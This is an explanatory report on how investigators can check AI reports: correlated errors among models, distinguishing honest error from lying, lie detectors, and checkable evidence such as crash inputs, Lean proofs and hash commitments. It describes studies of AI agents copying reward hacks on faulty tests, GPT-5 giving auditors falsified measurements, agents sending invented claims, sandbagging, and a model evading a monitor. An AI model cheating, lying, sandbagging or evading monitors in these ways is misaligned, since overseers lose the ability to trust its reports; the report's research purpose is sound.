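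Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The excess was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7. These samples are small, and all the models are now well behind the best. But if models' errors keep becoming more correlated as the models improve, newer models could be less independent.

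### When witnesses see one another's work

Communication can make agents behave alike when they otherwise would not. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade the agents to cheat, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test, or report the problem.

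In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

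That comparison alone might overstate the influence of neighbours, because agents in the same network worked on the same problem and some problems may have led to more cheating than others. Vaid's controlled experiments are stronger evidence. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected only partly reduced cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

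The effect varied between models and did not always last. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents also kept the share of cheats on the first problem to 12% instead of 30%.

It is less clear how strongly such behaviour spreads outside experiments. After several incidents involving groups of agents in 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concluded that undesired behaviour seemed to have spread between the agents. But the agents that found the shared message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to influence.

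Judging a report differs from writing code, so these percentages do not measure how often one witness would copy another's verdict. But they are a good reason to keep witnesses apart until each has recorded a verdict. That includes hiding claims that somebody has already rejected, since many agents copied cheats labeled as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work stops cheats from spreading, but has not done so.

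### Choosing witnesses

The evidence suggests that using models from different developers helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Rewording the question barely changed that number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

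Models trained on different data might share fewer misconceptions. But developers rarely publish enough about their data to compare it, so a team may have to measure how correlated the models' errors are instead of inferring it from how the models were made.

A team usually has more control over the method and the information. If an AI reads a log and reports that a pump is failing, a second model that reads the same log can misread it in the same way. HAL's twin computer was in a similar position, since it worked from HAL's own data. It would be more useful for one witness to read the log, another to examine the pump's vibration and a third to measure how fast the tank empties. On flight 888T, the weight calculation based on fuel used was evidence of this kind, because it did not need any of the angle-of-attack sensors.

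At least one witness should not be a language model. It could be a meter, a program that counts records or a person who examines the equipment. A person who reads only the AI's summary is a poor choice because they will miss whatever it omits. Suppose three language models have an average correlation of 0.4, which makes them worth 1.67 independent votes. Adding a fourth similar model raises this to 1.82, while adding an instrument with the same error rate and no correlation with the models raises it to 2.5. An ordinary majority vote can waste that advantage, since three models that share a mistake will outvote the instrument. If the instrument disagrees with all three models, the team should investigate before counting votes.

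### Measuring the remaining correlation

To find out how independent the chosen witnesses are, the team can give them all the same cases with known answers, such as planted faults, past incidents whose cause is certain and items known to be sound. Each witness should judge every case separately. For each pair, the team counts the errors of witness A, the errors of witness B and the cases that both got wrong. With *n* cases, the correlation is

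φ = (*n* × shared errors − A's errors × B's errors) / √(A's errors × A's correct answers × B's errors × B's correct answers).

Suppose that out of 200 cases A gets 20 wrong, B gets 30 wrong and they share 12 errors. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share 20 × 30/200, or 3. The correlation φ is (200 × 12 − 20 × 30)/√(20 × 180 × 30 × 170), or about 0.42, so A and B together count as about 1.4 independent votes. With only 200 cases, the 95% interval for φ runs from about 0.24 to 0.60. To get the effective number for a whole panel, the team averages φ over all pairs and uses the earlier formula.

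The cases need to be difficult enough for every witness to make some errors. If a witness makes none, the formula divides zero by zero, and a perfect score on easy cases doesn't show how the witness fails on hard ones. The cases should also resemble the disputes the team expects, as when measuring a single checker.

The team should calculate the correlation separately for faulty and sound items. When several witnesses all find nothing, the team needs to know how often they miss the same faults, and when they all report a fault, it needs to know how often they raise the same false alarms. Two code reviewers could be nearly independent in their false alarms but miss almost exactly the same bugs, and a single correlation across all items would not show this.

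## Telling honest error from deception

Independent checks can show that an AI's report is false, but not whether the AI was mistaken or lying. That depends on what the AI represented as true when it made the report. Nobody can observe this directly, so investigators have to infer it from what the AI says and does in other situations.

### What makes a report a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. The definition does not mention whether the statement is true. If an AI reports that a pump is failing, there are four possibilities:

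| | The AI represents the pump as failing | The AI represents the pump as sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The pump is failing** | honest and correct | a lie that happens to be true |
| **The pump is sound** | honest error | a lie |

An AI could invent a pump fault to get out of a task and happen to be right. Confirming the fault would then settle the dispute about the pump without showing that the AI had been honest.

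A record of accuracy is also poor evidence of honesty. Among 27 models that Ren and colleagues compared, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may differ.

Liars' Bench, a collection of test cases for lie detectors, counts any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition based on this definition, objects that the definition includes statements that deceive nobody. In one example, a model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

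### Asking without pressure

Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. Their benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, each built around a fact with a known answer. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement. The researchers then ask about the fact neutrally three times, and if it has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two indirect questions. A second language model reduces each reply to a plain answer so that a program can compare them. The researchers don't count it as a lie if the neutral answers conflict, which they label "no belief", or if the reply under pressure is vague, which they label evasion.

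The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. An error rate of about one in seven may be acceptable when comparing models over many scenarios, but it is too high to justify calling a single disputed report a lie.

Investigators can use the same method in a dispute about a fault. Suppose an agent misses a deadline and blames a disk error, but a technician finds the disk healthy. Investigators could give 20 fresh copies of the agent the same log, leave out the deadline, and ask whether the disk has failed. If 19 copies say that it has, the agent probably misread the log. If 19 say that the disk is healthy, the original report contradicts what the model concludes without pressure, so it may have been a lie. If the copies split 11 to 9, the agent probably had no settled belief to contradict.

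A changed answer is not enough to show deception, because models also change their answers at random. In the Anthropic-supported study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) at first counted a model as giving in to a user whenever its answer moved towards the user's opinion. But the user's hint sometimes moved answers away from that opinion, so many of these changes were probably due to chance. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with more information, about 25% of the labels changed. Investigators should therefore also measure how often the answer changes when nobody applies pressure.

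### When the AI has no stable belief

Comparing answers in this way assumes that the AI's belief was the same in both settings. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this assumption is often doubtful because a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Compared with its answer to a neutral question in another session, Gemini's claim to be Qwen in the first case would look like a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief.

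They also doubt that all the responses MASK counts as lies are attempts to deceive. In one scenario, a guard at a secret facility has to tell the president whether any documents are missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions, such as snapping to attention, which suggests that it was writing fiction. A real monitoring system could have a milder version of this problem. If its instructions describe it as the vigilant guardian of an ageing plant, it may report that working pumps are failing.

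A model's notes can also contain contradictory claims. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI agents that promoted a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned the tool down, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 kept both the rejection and the claim of validation in its memory notes, which it saw at every step. It then emailed other organisations to say that Heifer had validated the tool. Because its notes supported both claims, it is hard to say whether the emails contradicted what it believed.

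Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something that helps predict what a system will do, and they don't conclude that models have none. On this view, a model's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than its answers. For example, *Did you lie?* trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers then set tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings show the speaker's gender. Models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender in 78% of cases. An older model, which other researchers had trained to believe that the user was a woman, still assumed a man 23% of the time, so its denials were less clearly lies.

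In the disk dispute, investigators could check where the agent saved its work after reporting the error. If it kept its only copy on the disk it said was failing, its behaviour contradicted its report. This is stronger evidence than two conflicting answers, though an agent may fail to connect a warning with its own next step.

### Models that misdescribe themselves

Reports about an AI's own reasons or internal state are harder to judge, because the AI may not have accurate access to them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines according to hidden weights on five features, such as noise and price. The researchers never trained the model to describe these weights.

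Partway through training, the model's choices fitted the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its description of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices revealed. With more training, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The earlier model misdescribed its own decisions although nothing had trained it to lie, and someone who compared its description with its choices could easily have accused it of deception.

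Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart without relying on their descriptions. They estimated which parts of each model mattered for choosing and which for describing the choice. The two sets of parts were more similar in models that described themselves accurately (0.34 on average, where 1 is a perfect match) than in the others (0.08). The method requires access to a model's internals, and they have shown it only in this narrow setting.

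In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested self-knowledge by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. They often added details that nobody could verify.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense. The model normally called this an accident. But if Lindsey also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's earlier processing, the model accepted the word as intended. A model can therefore be wrong about whether it meant to say something. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence for such self-knowledge is mixed, and that any ability is narrow and unreliable.

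Investigators should therefore give more weight to what an AI says about the disk than to its explanation of why it reported a disk error. A wrong explanation may be only a plausible story about a process the AI cannot inspect. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that this may have happened when models chose a wrong answer because someone had marked it with a star, then justified the answer without mentioning the star.

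### Four tests

Four tests can help separate honest error from deception, although each has a weakness:

| Test | Honest error predicts | Deception predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in a neutral setting | the same false answer | a true answer | the new setting may change the belief |
| Change who gains from the report | about the same error rate | more false reports when the AI gains | the AI may recognise the test |
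| Show contrary evidence | a correction | a defence or a new story | some models give in to any objection |
| Count which way errors lean | errors in both directions | mostly errors that favour the AI | training can cause a lean |

Investigators could test whether incentives affect false reports by running the agent 200 times on the log of a healthy disk. In half the runs, a disk error would excuse a missed deadline, and in the other half it would mean redoing the work. Suppose the agent falsely reports an error in 24 of the first 100 runs and 8 of the second. The difference is 16 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 26), so the incentive very probably affects the reports. But 8 of the 24 false reports would probably have occurred anyway, so the result does not show that any particular one was a lie.

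There is evidence that incentives affect real models' honesty. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations, and that the goals in its instructions significantly affected how deceptive it was.

Smith and colleagues also suggest varying what the listener is likely to believe. A dog that wants to play outside may whine at the door, making its owner think it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, investigators could tell some copies of the agent that a technician will examine the disk within the hour. Fewer false reports from those copies would suggest that the agent is taking the listener into account, although they might just be reading the log more carefully.

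Honest error is harder to distinguish from deception if the AI suspects a test. OpenAI reported in 2026 that one of its models reasoned so elaborately about how it was being evaluated that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in a test.

Showing an agent contrary evidence also needs a control, because many models respond to an objection by apologising and admitting that they made something up, whether or not they did. Investigators should show one copy of the agent the genuine disk test. They should show another copy, which has correctly reported a fault, a fake test result showing a healthy disk. If both copies withdraw their reports, the agent is probably just agreeable. Refusing to withdraw doesn't prove deception either, since an honest but overconfident model may also refuse.

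For the last test, suppose investigators find 20 false reports and 16 of them favour the AI's apparent interest. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 16 or more favouring the AI would be

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%.

The numbers in brackets are the ways of choosing which 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 reports favour the AI. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation, but only if the errors were equally likely to go either way. An agent that mostly reports on its own work has more opportunities to err in its own favour. If 70% of its honest errors would favour it, the probability of 16 or more rises to 24%. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, whereas ten reports based on one misread log are closer to a single error. Someone should decide what counts as favouring the AI before seeing which reports are false, or they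 may be tempted to find a motive for each one.

### How training can produce a lean without intent

Even when an agent's errors lean in one direction too strongly to be chance, they may not be deliberate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its task succeeded, and the grader rewards any claim of success unless it detects a failure. If the grader detects only one failure in five, a false claim of success earns a reward 80% of the time. If reporting failure earns nothing, training will push the agent towards claiming success whenever it is unsure. The agent can learn to do this without representing the claim as false or considering what anyone will believe.

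According to OpenAI, some training data rewards a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

Over two weeks, the agents in AI Village tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. The falsehoods were often self-serving, such as invented testimonials and user numbers. But AI Village found no case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie. Before inventing one set of figures, an agent wrote only that growth numbers would "demonstrate relevance". Another model, o3, often filled gaps with made-up placeholders, such as a username, and later treated them as real, probably because the note that they were invented was lost when its memory was compressed.

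Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not detect. The model may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording that happened to score well. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

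A habit of false reporting tends to continue even when it no longer helps, so it is easier to find and train away than planned deception. A model that plans its false reports may stop making them whenever it expects a check.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's confession training tries to remove the incentive to hide a bad answer. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing admitted in the confession affects the reward for the original answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

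The judge of a confession can be fooled too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually still be the better strategy. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the violation is better as long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time. That condition should be easy to meet, because a fault is easier to verify once someone has pointed it out.

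One test of the idea used the word-count task in which a model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)". The judge was deliberately one that was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to exploit this, and the judge noticed fewer of the answers that broke the rules. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its violations. Its confessions were also accurate when it had followed the rules, so it was not just confessing to everything.

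In OpenAI's wider tests, the model committed a violation and did not confess it in 4.4% of runs. It was more likely to leave a violation unconfessed when it was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. So if a model trained this way makes a false report and does not confess, confusion becomes a more likely explanation. Suppose, for example, that a model fails to confess 30% of the violations it commits out of confusion but only 3% of its intentional ones. If the two kinds are equally common, confusion accounts for 91% of the unconfessed violations (0.30/0.33).

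This reasoning assumes that the training also works on the kind of lie in dispute. A later version of the model did worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), in which it was told that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not clearly say that it had done so to stay below the limit, and that motive is what separates deception from error.

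Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may answer investigators' questions honestly but not mention problems the investigators did not think to ask about.

### Lie detectors

A more direct approach is to build a detector that classifies each statement as honest or a lie. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

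Training raised the detectors' score from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies they had seen before. On unfamiliar kinds, they scored only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models did when simply asked. The detectors seem to have learned what particular settings looked like. For example, training on one kind of false claim of inability helped them detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

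A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. But the labels in the main experiments came from GPT-5, so the score partly measures how well the two models agree. GPT-5 agreed with a human reviewer on 60 to 100% of examples, depending on the category, and most categories had only about ten examples. Models did better when asked whether "the AI" in a conversation had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. An investigator should therefore present the transcript to a model as someone else's work.

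*Did you lie?* tested four detectors on models trained to hide something. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors used the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Their median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 when models were told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 when models had been trained to hide something. The fourth detector, a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, scored 0.82. However, the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

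Detectors scored higher in the July 2026 lie-detection competition, which attracted 19 teams. EleutherAI's best detector reached 0.945 AUROC with access to the suspect model's internals and 0.926 without it. Another team overtook it on the last day, scoring about 0.97 with access and 0.95 without. EleutherAI's method relied mainly on a small language model that first answered the question itself, then judged whether the suspect model's reply was false or misleading.

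This works well for world knowledge, such as whether Fiji is a country, because the judge and the suspect have learned much of the same material. EleutherAI showed how strong the effect is with 120 trivia questions. The suspect could reliably answer half of them, but it gave the same reply to all 120, saying it did not know. The replies contained no clue about which were lies, yet three judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking only whether one of the judges could answer each question correctly gave a score of about 0.82.

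A judge's training data would not cover a dispute about a particular disk or pump. The judge would have to examine the log, which would make it another source of evidence about the fault. Simple detectors that read the suspect's activations were also unreliable, and each of the five rated lies as less suspicious than honest answers on at least one set of cases. EleutherAI warns that these tests mostly involve clearly false claims, while an agent on a long task could mislead people by leaving things out.

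### How common mistakes and lies are

The interpretation of a detector's alarm depends on how common lies are, but there is better evidence about mistakes than about lies. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In a 2026 ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, and the next lowest rates were 12% and 13%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, answered 67% of the questions correctly, so even it had many opportunities to guess.

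Hallucination rates count wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that answered two-thirds of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on half of the rest would have a rate of 50% but be wrong about 17% of the time overall. The questions also test memory, so an agent with a log to read may do better. Still, guessing is a more plausible explanation for a false report when the model has a high rate than when it usually declines if it does not know. A guess is not quite an honest error, because the model may not represent its answer as true or false. Asking neutral questions repeatedly can help reveal guessing, since guesses are more likely to vary.

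There is no comparable rate for lies, only observed cases of reasoning that could support them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions might affect its later training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. A model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals.

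In the cases that Højmark and Newman describe, the model seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards. A model can also consider the effects of training without making a false report. These cases make strategic deception more plausible, but they do not show what share of false reports are lies. AI Village ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and found none that stated an intention to lie and then lied, although a model could lie without writing down its intention.

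### What a 5% false alarm rate means

Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest errors. For 10,000 false reports, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Share of false reports that are lies | Lies flagged | Honest errors flagged | Chance that a flagged report is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

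If one false report in 100 is a lie, about six out of seven accusations based on this detector would be wrong. Even if the detector caught every lie, the chance that a flagged report is a lie would rise only from 14% to 17%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% before a flagged report was as likely to be a lie as an honest error.

*Did you lie?* tested three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained liars. At a 5% false alarm rate, this means it caught only 35% of lies. If one in 100 false reports were a lie, a flagged false report would have a 7% chance of being a lie.

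The 5% may not hold in practice either. Developers often set a detector's threshold using ordinary conversations, and disputed fault reports may look more suspicious even when they are honest. Small errors in the threshold can also change the results a lot. *Did you lie?* re-examined a detector that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After the researchers corrected a problem in how the code set the threshold, the detector caught 73.2%.

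Such a detector can still help a team decide which reports to investigate. In the 1-in-100 example, it would narrow 10,000 false reports down to 575 while keeping 80 of the 100 lies. For those 575, investigators could then repeat the questions without pressure and vary who gains, which would be too much work for all 10,000.

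## Asking for evidence that needs no trust

Investigators can sometimes avoid the question of whether an AI is honest by asking it for something they can check themselves. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works, without trusting whoever supplied the numbers. Similarly, an AI that reports a fault can provide an input that crashes the program, a failing test, a counterexample or a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI's confession training also relies on checking being easier than finding.

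### From a report to a crash

In March 2026, Anthropic logged a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found in wabt, a set of tools for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0GNNMNPS · wabt* (2026), one of the tools, `wat2wasm`, crashes on a 27-byte file whose full contents are `(module(func(@custom "a")))`.

A sceptical maintainer could check the report as follows:

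1. Save that line as a file.
2. Build a copy of `wat2wasm` from before the fix, with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it uses memory that it shouldn't.
3. Run the copy on the file with the option `--enable-annotations`.
4. Compare the crash with the report, which says that it happens while a function named `WriteExpr` is looking up the annotation's name.

The program crashed in all three runs that Anthropic reports. A maintainer who reproduces the crash does not need to trust Claude or Anthropic that it happens, but the crash does not confirm everything in the report. Claude had called the flaw a heap buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of a block of memory, whereas AddressSanitizer detected only an attempt to read an invalid address. Claude blamed a calculation that went below zero and produced a nonsensical text length. The crash fits that explanation, but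 confirming it requires examining the code. The outside firm Ada Logics judged the flaw real and critical, and a patch came out on 17 June. Running the same file on the patched version would show whether the patch stopped this crash.

Some reports come without a demonstration. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-WG9N02WM · libjxl* (2026) describes a flaw in an image library that Claude found by analysing the code without running it. The report identifies the faulty buffer and says that images with more than 8 bits of depth will overflow it, but includes no such image. The maintainer knows where to look but has to create a test image. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says that its reports typically include reproduction steps or a demonstration "where possible".

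The maintainer should run any demonstration on an isolated machine, because a file from an untrusted source could do more than crash the program. Reading the AI's account of a run is not enough, since the fake curl report also included debugging output.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can be much harder to check than a crash. Proof assistants such as Lean reduce the work. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a precise language, and a program called the kernel then checks every step.

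In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The translation exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as typos and missing conditions. Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy.

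The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) names one counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), and says that Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on the repair. The theorem was true, and Axiom proved it another way.

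Experts had relied on the 1986 argument for 40 years. If the agents had only failed to translate it into Lean, that would have been weak evidence of an error, because they might have misunderstood it. A counterexample is much stronger evidence, because a group theorist can check whether the assertion holds for PSL₂(49) without knowing how Axiom found it.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step of the new proof. Nobody has to read 43.1 million lines to find out whether the agents made a logical mistake. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

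Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example of a formal statement that does not match the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, which includes 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

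A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone restricted *a*, *b* and *c* to prime numbers, the resulting statement would have a short, correct proof, and the kernel would accept it.

The meaning of Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and it calls Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a wrongly defined sporadic group would probably leave a real one off the list, making the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof would not rule out a mistake that narrowed the theorem.

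Sometimes the Lean code is about a different result. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but Xena found that the main theorem in the code was the paper's Corollary 5.4.

A correct formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Whether the difference matters depends on what is in dispute. A checked proof of the right statement shows that the theorem is true, but not that a particular written argument is sound. For example, the 1986 argument is still wrong even though Lean has verified the classification.

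### When the proof checker is wrong

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda. Another researcher reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which left no doubt that the checker was at fault. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after that report.

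Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught them all. Another checker, lean4lean, however, shared the bug behind the Collatz proof because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. A second checker is therefore most useful if it is up to date and written independently.

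*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it is consistent, but the official kernel checked that proof, so the two are not entirely independent.

Checking a large proof can also require a large computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. Running the check on Anthropic's machine requires a little trust in Anthropic, which a second run elsewhere could remove.

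### Showing that a report has not changed

Publishing a demonstration of a security flaw before there is a fix would help attackers. Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard therefore starts with a hash, the kind of short code that can also confirm whether an AI and a checker received the same data. Anthropic describes the process:

1. Anthropic writes the details of the finding in a fixed format, so that the same details always produce exactly the same text.
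2. It calculates the text's SHA-3-512 hash, a code of 128 characters.
3. It publishes the hash in a public ledger, with a date.
4. After the disclosure period, it publishes the text.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash of that text and compare it with the one in the ledger.

Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-3-512 hash. A match is therefore very good evidence that Anthropic has not changed the text since it published the hash.

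The date is less certain. Anthropic says the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the hash. An outsider's copy would be better evidence. On 23 May 2026, Alan Coopersmith posted to a public mailing list the totals Anthropic was then displaying, 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects. If somebody had also posted the hashes, readers could be sure they existed by that day.

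A false report can have a valid hash, and the hash covers only what is in the text. For the wabt flaw, the fields for the program's version and the test file's hash are empty. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl* (2026), according to the hashed text, the type of crash could not be determined from the log. The published page gives a detailed explanation of the cause that is not in the hashed text. That explanation may well be correct, but the hash cannot show when it was written.

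Someone could also publish hashes of two opposite predictions and later reveal only the right one, so readers need to know how many hashes there were. Anthropic never removes hashes from its ledger, but if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date.

Witnesses can use hashes to commit to their verdicts before seeing one another's. Each should add a long random number to the verdict before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could hash "fault" and "no fault" and see which one matched.

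### Logs that identify a faulty computer

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, use hashes and signatures to record how a group of computers behave. Each computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Entry *k* has a sequence number *s*, a type *t* and some content *c*, and its hash is

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the items together. Each hash includes the previous one, so altering an old entry changes every hash after it. The sender of a message attaches a signed copy of its latest hash, and the receiver returns one of its own. After that, neither can rewrite its log without contradicting its own signature.

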